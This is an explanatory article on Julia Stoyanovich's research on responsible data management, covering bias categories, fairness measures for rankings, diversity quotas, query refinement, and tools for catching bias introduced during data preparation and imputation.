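# Julia Stoyanovich's research on responsible data management

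## What is responsible data management, and how did the research begin?

Julia Stoyanovich is a computer scientist at New York University (NYU) who studies how data about people is collected, prepared and used. The NYU Center for Data Science profile *Julia Stoyanovich* lists her as an associate professor of data science, computer science and engineering, and as director of the university's Center for Responsible AI. Her field is databases, the branch of computer science concerned with storing, combining and querying data. Since 2015, she and colleagues at several other universities have argued that this field can do much to make automated decisions fair, lawful and open to scrutiny. They call the work responsible data management, which means building ethical and legal requirements into the collection, preparation, use and deletion of data.

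Stoyanovich, Abiteboul and colleagues (2022) set out the general position in *Responsible Data Management*, published in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists. They wrote that much research on fair and interpretable machine learning is confined to the "last mile" of data analysis, where researchers take a finished dataset as given and work on the model. They argued that decisions during data collection and preparation strongly affect how robust, fair and interpretable a system is, and that its builders remain responsible for it after they deploy it. Developers should therefore ask where their data came from and how long it stays valid, what they are automating and why, and whether the system has had unforeseen consequences.

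Abiteboul and Stoyanovich (2018) illustrate the first claim with an invented example in *Transparency, Fairness, Data Protection, Neutrality*. A database query returns 900 men and 100 women, whom a program must sort into accepted and rejected. Women are half of the wider population, and a common fairness rule, statistical parity, requires the accepted group to have the same make-up as that population. The program must therefore accept equal numbers of men and women, which gives a woman in the pool nine times a man's chance of acceptance. If a slightly looser query had returned 1,000 men and 500 women, the same rule would give a woman only twice a man's chance. Abiteboul and Stoyanovich conclude that loosening the query is the more effective remedy, though this depends on whether a looser query can still return suitable people.

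### Automated decision systems

The group calls the systems at issue automated decision systems, a term with no agreed definition. New York City's task force on these systems, on which Stoyanovich served by mayoral appointment, struggled for months to write one. In 2022, Stoyanovich and colleagues proposed four criteria. The system must process data about people, some of which may be sensitive or proprietary, and help make decisions that significantly affect people's lives and livelihoods. It must also combine human and automated decision-making, and be designed to improve efficiency and, where applicable, to promote equitable access to opportunity.

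Their running example is hiring. Following a 2018 report by Miranda Bogen and Aaron Rieke, they describe it as a funnel with four stages. An employer first sources candidates through advertisements and outreach, then screens them on experience and skills, then interviews some of them, and finally selects whom to hire and at what pay. Software may assist at every stage. Both the whole funnel and a single component, such as a résumé screener, meet the four criteria. Bogen and Rieke noted that the new tools seldom decide to hire anyone but often reject people automatically, and a person can lose out before applying if the advertisement never reaches her.

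The criteria do not mention artificial intelligence. A spreadsheet formula can qualify, depending on what people use it for, but a calculator does not, because it has no context of use. The authors exclude self-driving cars to focus on systems for which a human has final responsibility. They include advertising platforms, because people negotiate and review the conditions under which these run, as well as actuarial models, health screening tools and music recommenders. Music recommenders are an odd fit for a definition based on effects on livelihoods, unless it refers to the livelihoods of musicians. The authors deliberately keep the definition broad and would adjust the strictness of oversight to the domain, the stakes and the applicable law.

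*Responsible Data Management* (Stoyanovich, Howe and Jagadish, 2020), an earlier paper with the same title, had a fifth criterion. It counted a system as an automated decision system only if the system was also subject to auditing for legal compliance and, at least potentially, to public disclosure. The 2022 list leaves this out, so a system can qualify even if nobody may inspect it.

The 2020 paper also explains why hiring raises a problem about data. Due process requires an employer to apply the same procedure to every candidate. The three authors argue that an employer cannot show this just by proving that the same code ran on everyone, because the data may represent groups differently. A group with few past employees has few past records, and one group may leave a field blank more often than another. Either difference can make a model's predictions less accurate for some groups, even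 though the code is the same for all applicants.

### Three kinds of bias

The group classifies the sources of such unfairness using categories that Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum published in 1996. Pre-existing bias comes from society and shows up in the data. Technical bias comes from how the system itself operates, which may introduce unfairness or worsen existing unfairness. Emergent bias comes from how people use a system once it is in place.

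Stoyanovich and colleagues illustrate pre-existing bias with the SAT, a standardized test for American college applicants. Average scores on the mathematics section differ between racial groups. Whether people see bias in this difference depends on what they think the scores reflect. Those who think the test measures academic potential will see none, while those who think scores mostly reflect preparation courses and family circumstances will call the data biased, and may want to drop the score or compare applicants only with others in their racial group.

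The authors explain the difficulty by comparing data to a mirror. A reflection may look wrong because the mirror is warped, as when a faulty measurement process magnifies some parts of the world and shrinks others. It may also look wrong because the world itself is unjust, or for both reasons. Nobody can tell these cases apart from the reflection alone, so anyone correcting a dataset must state what distortion they assume, or verify it from outside, before they can decide whether a correction makes sense. Even then, correcting the data does not change the world it describes.

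Outside evidence can sometimes help. The 2020 paper cites work by Kristian Lum and William Isaac on Oakland, California, where two areas with non-white and low-income populations had 200 times more drug-related arrests than other areas. Estimates based on a 2011 national survey suggest that drug users were spread almost evenly across the city. Since police also patrol poor neighborhoods more often, there is good reason to doubt that the arrest records measure drug use. This is not proof, however, and many datasets have no such second source.

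Where evidence is lacking, Stoyanovich and colleagues turn to an account by Sorelle Friedler, Carlos Scheidegger and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who separate a person's true qualities from the observable stand-ins for them. An employer may care about grit but see only a college grade average, or care about knowledge of the job but see only years of experience. One extreme belief is that the stand-ins closely match the qualities ("what you see is what you get"). The opposite belief is that groups are equal in these qualities and that structural bias has distorted the stand-ins ("we are all equal"). Only the second belief justifies statistical parity. Stoyanovich and colleagues still call parity a blunt instrument, because it determines how many women an employer should interview but not which ones.

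They find more guidance in philosophical theories of equal opportunity, which separate a person's effort from circumstances they should not be held accountable for. A formal version forbids using race or gender directly but permits features that act as proxies for them. A "luck egalitarian" version measures effort by a person's rank within their own group, which is close to comparing SAT scores group by group. They treat the choice between these versions as a moral one that a dataset cannot settle.

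Technical bias is easier to deal with in one respect, because engineers can in principle measure a distortion their system introduces, trace its cause and check whether a repair worked, and nobody disputes that they should try. Much of the group's later software concerns errors of this kind, such as a cleaning step that fills blank gender fields with "male" because that is the most frequent answer. Emergent bias is harder to catch because it appears outside the system's direct control. A hiring manager who trusts a tool's recommendations will keep hiring the kind of person it recommends, and the workforce becomes less diverse over time. Poor measures of success can reinforce this pattern. One résumé screening company found that its model treated the name Jared and high school lacrosse experience as strong signs of a good employee.

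### Why database researchers, and within what limits

The group has had to argue separately that unfairness is a problem for people who build databases. Stoyanovich and colleagues first point out that data-management software is a natural central place to enforce rules. Databases already hold correctness constraints in one place, so programmers don't have to rewrite them for each application, and the group would like fairness and interpretability requirements to work the same way. They add that their field combines theory with system building, which suits it to studying which trade-offs between legal requirements and efficiency are feasible. They also say its practical focus would help in writing standards for audits and disclosure.

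Members of the field offered their colleagues these reasons to expect a contribution, but the colleagues had grounds for hesitation. Stoyanovich, Howe and colleagues (2018), in *Panel*, observed that database researchers had "not been significantly involved" in the movement for fair and accountable algorithms, although they owned the systems that produce the algorithms' input data. The four panelists put the objections to a conference audience as open questions, asking whether these were "soft topics" better left to policy and whether attention to them would dilute the field's technical competence. They planned a debate, with assigned sides and an audience vote, on whether transparency is achievable, which definition of fairness is right, and who is to blame when, say, a data-cleaning program with only a "best effort" guarantee makes a mistake.

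Stoyanovich and her coauthors call the problems "socio-legal-technical" and say it would be naïve to expect purely technical solutions to suffice. The 2020 paper seeks a position between the belief that technology can repair structural discrimination by itself and the belief that every technical attempt is "fairwashing", a cover for discrimination. It says that a technical step may not help at all, so someone has to check. Responsibility also cannot be fully automated, because a program can carry out some of the duties of legal compliance but a person must answer for the decision. The researchers see their job as building systems that "expose the knobs" to that person. The 2022 article leaves non-technical remedies outside its scope, although the researchers consider them vital.

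### Origins and funding

Abiteboul and Stoyanovich first called publicly for "responsible" data analysis in *Le Monde* in October 2015. The following March, Stoyanovich, Abiteboul and Miklau (2016) made the case to database researchers in *Data, Responsibly*, a tutorial at a conference in Bordeaux. They already used Friedman and Nissenbaum's three kinds of bias. Most of the technical work they presented came from outside database research, chiefly from data mining and algorithms.

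That July the three of them and Gerhard Weikum, of the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, organized a week-long seminar, also called "Data, Responsibly", at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German center for computer science research meetings. Schloss Dagstuhl's page *Data, Responsibly* (2016) lists 39 participants, including social scientists, data journalists and people working on policy. Bill Howe of the University of Washington, H. V. Jagadish of the University of Michigan, Friedler and Venkatasubramanian all attended. Abiteboul, Miklau and colleagues (2016) wrote in the seminar report, *Data, Responsibly (Dagstuhl Seminar 16291)*, that responsible use of data was "not yet part of the mainstream research agenda in computer science". The organizers knew of several collaborations that began during the week.

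Data, Responsibly also became the name of a continuing project, which Stoyanovich set up while teaching at Drexel University in Philadelphia. The project's stated purpose is to study the foundations of responsible data science and turn the results into tools.

The main early money came from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), through a grant named Foundations of Responsible Data Management that ran from September 2017 to August 2021. The University of Washington's *Responsible Data Science* page names Stoyanovich as the lead investigator and Howe, Jagadish and Gerome Miklau, of the University of Massachusetts Amherst, as her partners. According to the award record on Grantome, a website that lists research grants, the project had three aims:

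- to find, profile and combine datasets responsibly;
- to let people state requirements for fairness, representativeness and diversity in a database query, and to have the system check and enforce them;
- to build in data protection, including ways to share sensitive data, and to study the trade-off between privacy and transparency.

The record gives a sum of $365,000, which covers the Amherst share only.

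A second NSF project grew out of the first. The University of Michigan (2019) announced a two-year partnership with NYU and the University of Washington, later named the Framework for Integrative Data Equity Systems (FIDES). Several of the collaborators had proposed a separate software platform called Fides in 2017. The Michigan Institute for Data Science's *Framework for Integrative Data Equity Systems* page lists Jagadish, Howe and Stoyanovich among five lead investigators. The project dealt with agencies' reluctance to share sensitive records with researchers for fear of misuse, which slows research most in areas that have much to gain from it, such as human services. The investigators planned methods for processing such datasets safely and for combining many datasets that cover the same places and times. They also planned "nutritional labels", short standard summaries to help users judge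 whether a dataset or model suits a purpose. In March 2020 they held a two-day workshop by video call with researchers and people from outside academia.

With the most recent award, Stoyanovich and Ludovic Righetti, a roboticist at NYU, are adding required courses on responsible AI and robotics to graduate engineering degrees, according to NYU Tandon, the university's engineering school. Their partners are Ukrainian Catholic University, the Technical University of Munich and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, and the plan includes workshops to train teachers at these institutions. Righetti is concerned that most robotics technology can be used for military or harmful purposes and that few universities teach students how to deal with this. The NSF award record lists an estimated total of $399,999 to NYU for September 2025 to August 2028.

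### Uptake among database researchers

Senior database researchers meet roughly every five years to assess their field. After a meeting in October 2023, *The Cambridge Report on Database Research* (Ailamaki, Madden and colleagues, 2025) said that responsible data management had entered the field's mainstream research agenda over the past decade. It pointed to keynotes, tutorials and papers at leading conferences, without counting them. This looks like a large change since the Dagstuhl report of 2016. The Cambridge report is not an independent assessment, because Stoyanovich is one of its 46 authors and its passage on future work repeats the "last mile" argument in almost the same terms as the 2022 article. Still, 45 other prominent researchers signed it. It is also a little more cautious than she had been in the 2020 paper, which called the field "uniquely positioned to lead", whereas the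 report calls it "perhaps a natural choice".

Better evidence that the idea has spread comes from four researchers at Australian universities who did not co-write any of the group's articles. In *RAIDS*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) cite both the 2022 article and the earlier one by Abiteboul and Stoyanovich, but argue that existing work does not go far enough. They say that audits, documentation and records of where data came from make problems visible, but are usually separate from the running system and don't change what it does. They propose that every processing step pass on, along with its output, whether the evidence supports that output, whether it satisfies limits such as privacy and fairness rules, and what may be done with it next. A public-service system could then answer when the evidence is strong, attach a warning when it is incomplete, and withhold an automated decision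 while a risk of discrimination remains. Abiteboul and Stoyanovich had asked for something close to this when they called responsibility a systems requirement. RAIDS is so far a design and a list of research problems, and Yang and colleagues report no working system or experiment.

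## How can a ranking or selection be made fair and diverse?

Many automated decision systems allocate scarce places by ranking people. An employer with 500 applicants and time for ten interviews sorts them by score and invites the top-k, in this case the ten with the highest scores. Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich (2021) note in their survey, *Fairness in Ranking*, that most research on fair machine learning dealt with classification instead. A classifier gives each person a label, such as "likely to repay", independently of the labels it gives to others, so in principle a bank can approve everyone. In a ranking, a person can move up only if someone else moves down.

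People also pay the most attention to the top of a list. Researchers often model this with a logarithmic discount, which gives second place about 63% of the attention of first place, third place 50% and tenth place 29%. Others assume that attention falls by the same proportion with each place.

In the survey's example, a university will choose four applicants to interview from a pool of four men and four women. Each applicant's score is the sum of a school grade and two SAT results. The four highest scorers are three men and one woman, whose scores total 47. If the university wants women to fill half of the places, it must replace the man in fourth place, who scored 10, with a woman who scored 8, which lowers the total to 45. If it also wants men and women balanced at every point down the list, it must move the woman in third place up to second.

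Fairness and diversity can each be a reason for such a swap. Zehlike and her coauthors use "diversity" for a technical property that anyone can check by counting: the top-k includes enough members of several groups, which may overlap. They write that fairness is "never purely technical", because it depends on a set of values and on how people will use the ranking. A diversity rule may serve fairness, but it may also have another purpose. For example, a medical researcher may want patients of all ages in a study so that the data are representative.

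### Measuring fairness down the list

Yang and Stoyanovich (2016), in *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Outputs*, adapted statistical parity to rankings. Their main measure, normalized discounted difference (rND), compares a protected group's share of the top 10, top 20, top 30 and so on with its share of the whole list. Earlier cut-off points count for more. The formula is:

rND = (1/Z) × Σ |pᵢ − p| / log₂ i, for i = 10, 20, …, N

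N is the number of candidates, pᵢ is the protected group's share of the top i, and p is its share overall. Z is the largest possible total for a list and group of those sizes, so the result ranges from 0 (proportional at every cut-off) to 1 (as far from proportional as possible).

Suppose that 10 of 20 candidates are women and only 2 of them reach the top 10. Women make up 0.2 of the top 10 and 0.5 of the full list, and dividing the difference of 0.3 by log₂ 10 gives 0.090. At position 20 the difference is zero because the list is complete. The worst list would have no women in the top 10, which gives 0.5 divided by log₂ 10, or 0.151. Dividing 0.090 by 0.151 gives an rND of 0.6.

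A list with 8 women in the top 10 would also score 0.6, because the formula uses only the size of the difference, not its direction. The score would be the same whether the two women came first and second or ninth and tenth, because the first cut-off is at ten.

Yang and Stoyanovich tested the measure on artificial lists whose unfairness they controlled, and rND was lowest for the fairest lists, as it should be. They then applied it to records of nearly 7,000 criminal defendants. Ranking them by a program's prediction of whether they would reoffend gave an rND of 0.44 for race and 0.15 for gender. Two related measures replace the simple difference used in rND. One, rKL, uses Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two distributions, and can handle more than two groups. The other, rRD, uses ratios and works only when the protected group is a minority. The measures can give very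 different scores for the same ranking. Ranking the defendants by prior arrests gave 0.23 for race with rND but only 0.04 with rKL.

Other researchers soon took up the idea. *FA\*IR* (2017) introduced a statistical test of whether a protected group is under-represented and used it to construct rankings, whereas Yang and Stoyanovich had mostly audited existing rankings. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (2019), on LinkedIn's search tool for recruiters, adopted a measure similar to rKL and noted that it too does not show whether a group is over- or under-represented. *Evaluating Fairness in Argument Retrieval* (2021) applied all three measures to systems that search for arguments.

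Independent comparisons have been less favorable to rND. In *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics*, Raj and Ekstrand (2020) planned to test it alongside other measures on book recommendations and academic search results, but dropped it and related measures because they failed too often. Group membership was unknown for some items, and a list with fewer than ten items of known membership counts as perfectly fair because it never reaches the first cut-off. Missing labels also make Z hard to compute. The remaining measures often rated different systems as fairer. For single rankings, Raj and Ekstrand recommended attention-weighted rank fairness (AWRF), which adds up the attention each group receives and compares the result with a target. It can handle several groups and uncertain membership.

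Schumacher, Sikdar and colleagues (2022), in *Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings*, checked eleven measures against thirteen desirable properties, and most measures had only a few of them. They found three main faults in rND:

- It does not show which group is at a disadvantage.
- It can report more unfairness after a protected candidate changes places with a higher-placed, no better qualified candidate from the other group.
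- Its values depend on the length of the list and on the protected group's share of it.

Whether the second of these is a fault depends on the purpose. If women already have their proportional share of the top ten, adding another woman moves the list away from parity, and the score should get worse by Yang and Stoyanovich's definition. Schumacher and colleagues instead assume that the protected group has suffered past discrimination, so a change in its favor should always count as an improvement.

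The dependence on length is harder to defend. When a protected group makes up 30% of a list and all its members are at the bottom, the group could not be ranked any lower. Yet the original formula gives an rND of 1 for a list of 20 people and about 0.65 for a list of 100. AWRF has the same weakness, so neither measure is suitable for comparing lists of different lengths. The organizers of the 2022 fair-ranking challenge at TREC, a long-running series of tests for search systems, nevertheless chose a version of AWRF.

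### Quotas, and candidates who arrive one at a time

Stoyanovich's team changes a selection by using quotas, which set a minimum and sometimes a maximum number of places for each group. If order matters, there can be a separate minimum for the top 5, the top 10 and so on. The selector then looks for the set with the highest total score within these limits.

Fair and diverse selection is harder when candidates arrive one at a time and the selector must decide on each before seeing the next. The simplest version, with one job to fill, is called the secretary problem. The usual solution is to reject an initial batch of candidates to learn what good scores look like, then take the first person who beats them all. In 2018 Stoyanovich, Ke Yang and H. V. Jagadish extended the problem to choosing k people under minimum and maximum quotas for each group. The selector must turn away members of a group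 that has reached its maximum and keep enough places open for groups still below their minimum.

Yang, Gkatzelis and Stoyanovich (2019), in *Balanced Ranking with Diversity Constraints*, summarize the main lesson of that work as the need for the selector to process groups separately when their scores are likely to differ. Under a single standard, few members of a lower-scoring group would pass, and late arrivals could fill the group's reserved places regardless of their scores. The final set would then meet the quotas without including the group's best candidates.

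### Unfairness within a group

The 2019 paper shows that the same thing can happen even when the selector sees everyone at once. In its example, a committee has four places and twelve candidates, shown here with their scores:

| | White | Black | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | A (99), B (98) | E (91), F (91) | I (87), J (87) |
| Women | C (96), D (95) | G (90), H (89) | K (86), L (83) |

The committee must have two men, two women and at least one member of each race. The highest-scoring committee that meets these quotas is A, B, G and K, with 373 points. It includes the best men and the best white candidates, but the quotas work against the strongest members of the disadvantaged groups they are meant to help. The committee leaves out the two best women (C and D), the two best Black candidates (E and F) and the two best Asian candidates (I and J). This happens because G counts toward the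 quotas for both women and Black candidates, and K counts toward those for both women and Asian candidates, which leaves two places for A and B.

A committee of A, C, E and K has 372 points, one fewer, and includes the top-scoring man, woman and white candidate, as well as a top-scoring Black candidate. The problem remains because K is still chosen over D, another woman, who scored nine points more.

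To measure this, the authors divide the lowest score they accepted from a group by the highest score they rejected from it. A value below 1 means that the selection rejected someone who scored higher than a person it accepted from the same group. In the example, changing committees raises the value only slightly for women, from 0.90 to 0.91, and lowers it for men from 1 to 0.93. A second measure compares the total score of a group's selected members with the total for everyone in the group who scored at least as well.

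The remedy uses leximin, a rule from the economics of fair division. The program first makes the value for the worst-treated group as high as the quotas allow, then does the same for the next worst, and so on. Finally, it picks the highest-scoring set that preserves these values.

Stoyanovich and her colleagues tested this on 5,110 people from a US survey of medical spending and on 51 computer science departments. Before balancing, some groups in the medical data had values below 0.1, with young people and American Indians faring worst. Balancing raised the lowest values, partly to the disadvantage of white people. The diversity quotas alone reduced the total score by 28–34% in the medical data and 11–20% in the department data. Balancing reduced it by up to another 9%, and sometimes not at all. These losses are modest, but the scores were numbers of medical visits and publications. The losses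 could be quite different for an employer whose scores are closer together or further apart.

*Sampling Ex-Post Group-Fair Rankings* (2022) proved that exactly one method of drawing rankings at random satisfies three conditions: every ranking meets the quotas, members of each group appear in order of merit, and the draw assigns places to groups fairly. The method gives each place to a single group, so it does not resolve the conflict between overlapping quotas for race and gender.

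### Ranking on counterfactual scores

Quotas change the result without addressing why one group scores lower. In *Causal intersectionality for fair ranking*, Yang, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2020) adjust the scores instead. They also consider intersectionality, meaning that a person can face more than one kind of disadvantage. A shortlist can contain the right share of women and the right share of Black candidates but hardly any Black women. The combined disadvantage may also be greater than the sum of the separate disadvantages.

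The method needs a causal model, which consists of a diagram and a set of equations that describe how race and gender affect the score, directly or through other variables. A program estimates the equations from data. It then computes the score each candidate would have had as a member of one reference group, usually the most disadvantaged, while keeping the part of the original score that the equations do not explain. That part represents what is particular to the individual. The program then ranks everyone by the new scores.

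One of the test cases is an invented moving company that scores applicants partly on how much they can lift. In the simulated data, being male adds 1 unit of lifting ability, each unit adds 0.8 to the score, and being male adds another 0.12 directly. If the company regards lifting as a legitimate requirement, the method removes only the direct effect, and a man's score falls by 0.12 relative to a woman's. If the company doesn't, the method also removes the effect that runs through lifting, and his score falls by 0.92. The right choice depends on what an employer may fairly demand, which can't be determined from the data.

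The ranking is provably fair by the paper's definition only if the causal model is correct. The diagram must include the right causes, the data must be sufficient to estimate their effects, and no unmeasured factor can affect both an intermediate variable, such as lifting ability, and the final score. This last condition is a strong assumption because nobody can confirm it from the same data. Even with a correct model, estimation error makes the result only approximately fair.

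### Changing the query

A more recent method changes who enters the ranking without changing the scores. Abiteboul and Stoyanovich argued in 2018 that loosening a database query can be a better remedy than forcing parity on its results. In *Query Refinement for Diverse Top-k Selection*, Campbell, Stoyanovich and colleagues (2024) automated the search for a suitable change to the query.

In one example, a foundation gives scholarships to six students and extra money to the top three. Its query selects students with a grade average of at least 3.7 who belong to a robotics club, and ranks them by SAT score. The foundation wants at least three women among the six and at most one student from a high-income family among the top three. The original query selects two women and puts two students from high-income families in the top three. Widening the query to include students who took part in the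 Science Olympiad meets both requirements, but three of the original six lose their scholarships, including a woman from a low-income family.

The paper argues that this approach has a legal advantage because a new query applies the same criteria to everyone, while rearranging the finished list may treat people differently according to their group. But the software does use group membership when it searches for those criteria.

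The system looks for the smallest change to the query, and the user decides whether that means the fewest alterations to the criteria or the fewest changes in who ranks at the top. Sometimes no version of the query meets the limits, so the system accepts an average shortfall up to a tolerance that the user sets. Finding the smallest change is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast in every case. The system translates the problem into a mixed-integer linear program, a standard form for which good commercial solvers exist.

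The researchers ran 132 experiments, on data about astronauts, law students and medical patients and on a standard database benchmark. They found a solution in all but two, but they had chosen limits that a changed query could usually meet. The default tolerance was 50%, so where the limit called for five women in the top ten, three were enough. On the astronaut and law-student data, trying every possible query took more than an hour, while the optimized program finished within an hour.

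In one comparison that allowed no shortfall, the new system took about 11 seconds to find selection criteria that put 50 women in the top 100 law students. Erica, an earlier system that doesn't account for ranking order, took about 53 seconds but returned five alternatives. The new system's answer added a second region and raised the minimum grade average from 3.0 to 4.0. This was the smallest change by the distance formula, though an admissions officer might still consider it large.

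### Measures and real effects

Ben Green, who studies public policy and information at the University of Michigan, objects to judging algorithms mainly by measures of this sort. Green (2026) writes in *Ben Green on Algorithmic Realism*, a summary of his new book, that the ultimate test of an algorithm is "the impacts it generates in practice". He is criticizing data science in general. He told Hendrix (2026), in the interview *A Data Science Playbook for Social Justice*, about systems that satisfy measures of accuracy and fairness but fail because the intended users misunderstand the output or never wanted it.

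Guillaud (2026), in *Pour un réalisme algorithmique*, recounts a case from the book in which Green was supposed to help ambulances in Boston respond faster. Green found in the data that much of the demand was for social services, which ambulance crews were not equipped to provide. He and the emergency services proposed a separate team for those calls, and this freed ambulances for medical emergencies. A better formula for positioning ambulances would have left the need for social services unmet. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, similarly argues that the statistical properties of algorithms have at best a "nebulous relationship" with what happens to people.

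The objection applies to rankings too, since an employer can interview equal numbers of men and women and still hire only men. Tests of the methods above mostly measured representation, loss in score and running time on stored or simulated data, and did not track what happened to people after selection.

Zehlike and colleagues partly answer this question by arguing that the right fairness requirement depends on the values a decision-maker wants to put into practice. They match technical methods to those values to make the choice explicit. On this view, an rND of zero is evidence of fairness only for someone who holds the "we are all equal" belief behind statistical parity.

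This answers the objection that measures are treated as neutral facts, but it doesn't answer Green's main point, because a decision-maker can state her values openly and still fail to help anyone. One advantage of measures over outcomes is that an employer can check a shortlist before rejecting anyone, while evidence of real effects is available only after people have won or lost their places.

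## What goes wrong as data is prepared and deleted, and what can software catch?

Suppose 50 men and 50 women apply for a job, and the form lets them leave their gender blank. Four men and 20 women do so, so the employer has records of 46 men, 30 women and 24 people of unknown gender. Many programs cannot process blanks, so a data scientist fills them in with estimates, which is called imputation. A common setting in scikit-learn, a popular Python library for machine learning, inserts the most frequent recorded value. In this case that value is "male", so the data now contains 70 men and 30 women.

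The obvious alternatives are better but still wrong. Deleting the 24 incomplete records leaves women with about 39% of the total. Filling the blanks at random in the recorded proportions gives the same share on average. Both methods assume that men and women were equally likely to skip the question, which the completed forms alone cannot confirm.

Stoyanovich and colleagues describe this error, without the numbers, as an example of technical bias. They add that if the form offers only "male" and "female", non-binary applicants will leave the field blank, and even a sophisticated imputation method will then assign them one of the two. Some methods fill in only the most frequent categories, so they never assign anyone to a small group.

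Other routine steps can change a group's share without using the sensitive attribute. A filter that keeps only people with the ZIP code 10065, on Manhattan's wealthy Upper East Side, may change the racial make-up of the data. A join, which combines records from two tables, drops people who appear in only one of them. Suppose a hospital has 500 patients under 40 and 500 older ones, and clinical records exist for 60% of the younger group and 90% of the older. Joining the two tables leaves 300 younger and 450 older patients, so the younger group's share falls from 50% to 40%. Some programs use a ready-made dictionary to convert each name into a list of numbers. If they discard people whose names are not in the dictionary, they may mostly remove members of particular ethnic groups.

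A group may also be too small from the start. Stoyanovich and colleagues point out that a training set with 0.2% Native Americans may match the population and still contain so few that a model treats them as outliers. Abolfazl Asudeh, Zhongjun Jin and H. V. Jagadish developed a method to find combinations of attributes with too few records and identify what more the owner should collect, taking the cost into account. In their experiments, the extra data made a classifier more accurate for minority groups.

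### Tracing changes with mlinspect

In 2021, Grafberger, Stoyanovich and Schelter, in *Lightweight Inspection of Data Preprocessing in Native Machine Learning Pipelines*, introduced mlinspect, a software library that looks for such changes in a pipeline, the sequence of programmed steps that turns raw data into a trained model. It works on code that data scientists have already written with common Python libraries, in four steps:

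1. The data scientist chooses which checks to run and which attributes to watch, such as gender and age group.
2. mlinspect extracts a graph from the code. Each node is an operation, such as a filter, a join or an imputation, and the arrows show how data flows between them.
3. It attaches a note to each record and carries the note from one operation to the next. It can therefore still identify a person's group after the code has dropped the gender column or turned the table into a matrix of numbers.
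4. It compares each group's share before and after every operation and flags large changes.

Inspection adds a constant amount of work per record, according to *Instrumentation and Analysis of Native ML Pipelines via Logical Query Plans* (2024), so doubling the data roughly doubles that work. The same notes can support other checks, such as testing a model separately on different parts of the data.

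The 2022 article uses the case of Ann, who works for an invented job-search platform, to explain why data scientists need this help. Ann matches people to vacancies partly by estimating the salary they would expect. Some users have not entered their years of experience, so she fills the gaps with the most common value and picks a model with good overall accuracy. Later she notices that the model is less accurate for older users and that the platform often offers them jobs that pay less than they expect. Older users had left the field blank more often because they feared that a high number would expose them to age discrimination. The values Ann filled in were too low for them, which made their salary estimates too low as well.

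Ann could easily have missed the cause because her pipeline used several libraries and the data changed from a table to a matrix partway through. Checking only each age group's share of the data would not have revealed it, because filling in someone's missing experience does not change their age. Ann would have to compare the imputed values, or the rate of missing values, between age groups.

In the job application data, 46% of the records are marked "male", 30% are marked "female" and 24% are blank. Imputation marks all the blanks as "male", which raises the men's share to 70%. Software can flag that increase, but it can't tell that most of the blanks belonged to women, since nobody recorded that. It also can't decide whether a change is wrong. For example, filtering for one ZIP code is reasonable in a study of that neighborhood but suspect in a citywide hiring tool. Even a pipeline that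 preserves every group's share may pass on unfairness that was already in the data.

The tool's developers accept much of this. Grafberger, Guha and colleagues wrote in their software demonstration paper, *mlinspect*, that "bias detection cannot be fully automated". *Towards Interactively Improving ML Data Preparation Code via "Shadow Pipelines"* (2024) adds that mlinspect and similar tools require a high level of expertise and assume that users already know what kind of error they are looking for. As future work, the paper proposes software that maintains altered copies of a pipeline in the background while someone writes the code, and suggests improvements based on how the copies perform.

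### Testing ways to fill in missing values

Once Ann has found the problem, she still has to choose a better way to fill the gaps. Research on fair machine learning long gave little guidance, because many experiments began with clean data or dropped incomplete records. In 2020 Schelter, Stoyanovich and two colleagues released FairPrep, a framework for testing fairness methods on realistically prepared data. It kept the test data separate throughout and let researchers vary the cleaning method. The team found that the choice of cleaning method could change how well a fairness method worked, and that the erratic results of earlier studies often came from not tuning the models.

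*Still More Shades of Null* (Arif Khan, Herasymuk and colleagues, 2025) followed with a much larger comparison and presented Shades-of-Null, a test suite for imputation methods. The suite builds on three missing-data mechanisms that the statistician Donald Rubin defined in 1976. In the table, X is the full data, X_obs is the recorded part, and R marks which values are missing.

| Mechanism | Condition | Example: applicants' salaries |
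|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | P(R given X) = P(R) | A clerk loses some entries by accident |
| Missing at random | P(R given X) = P(R given X_obs) | People with less experience, which the form records, withhold their salary more often |
| Missing not at random | P(R given X) ≠ P(R given X_obs) | People with low salaries withhold them, and nothing else on the form accounts for it |

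The name "missing at random" is misleading, because the gaps follow a pattern that the recorded data can explain. When data is "missing not at random", the pattern depends on the missing values themselves.

Real data may combine all three mechanisms, and the pattern can change after a model goes into use, for example when applicants learn that a low salary counts against them. Arif Khan and colleagues say that nobody had tested either situation. They designed ten scenarios: three with a single mechanism throughout, six in which the mechanism differs between training and testing, and one with all three mixed.

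The researchers tried 15 techniques for handling missing values, from deleting incomplete records to deep learning. They used seven datasets on lending, hiring, marketing, education and health, which had 952 to 302,640 records each. With six types of model, this came to 29,736 pipelines. The researchers also fixed several bugs in existing imputation software, including some that let information leak from the test data.

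The datasets were complete, so the researchers removed values, usually 30%, in patterns they considered socially plausible. In one scenario for the diabetes data, they removed family history for 20% of women and 10% of men. In another, they removed it for 25% of people with diabetes in the family and 5% of those without.

**Accuracy.** The main measure was F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a model finds most of the positive cases and gives few false alarms. Deleting incomplete records did worst, lowering F1 by as much as 0.1 on the diabetes data when values were missing not at random. Three machine-learning methods generally did best, but simple ones were often close. The slowest of the three took about 29 hours to train on the largest dataset, while filling gaps with the median or the most common value took under a second. A newer method, NOMI, came close to the best in about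 six minutes. Two methods designed for values missing not at random did no better on them than the other leading methods.

**Fairness.** The researchers compared the true positive rate between groups, meaning the share of people who get a positive decision among those who should. When missing values followed the same pattern in training and testing, most methods produced about the same difference between groups as a model trained on complete data. The difference stayed near zero on a German credit dataset and near 0.2, or 20 percentage points, on a bank marketing dataset. By contrast, BoostClean, which cleans data and trains the model together, halved the difference on the bank data and almost removed a difference of 0.1 on the income data, but slightly increased the difference on two other datasets.

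Results were much less predictable when the pattern of missing values changed. On the diabetes data, a method called MissForest kept accuracy steady despite such changes. After training on values missing completely at random, it also preserved fairness if 30% were missing in both training and testing, but not if the training rate was 10% or 50%. After training on values missing at random, the opposite happened. An employer could therefore choose a method that looks fair in development but is unfair in use. However, the diabetes results come from one dataset of fewer than 1,000 people, and some of the variation may be chance.

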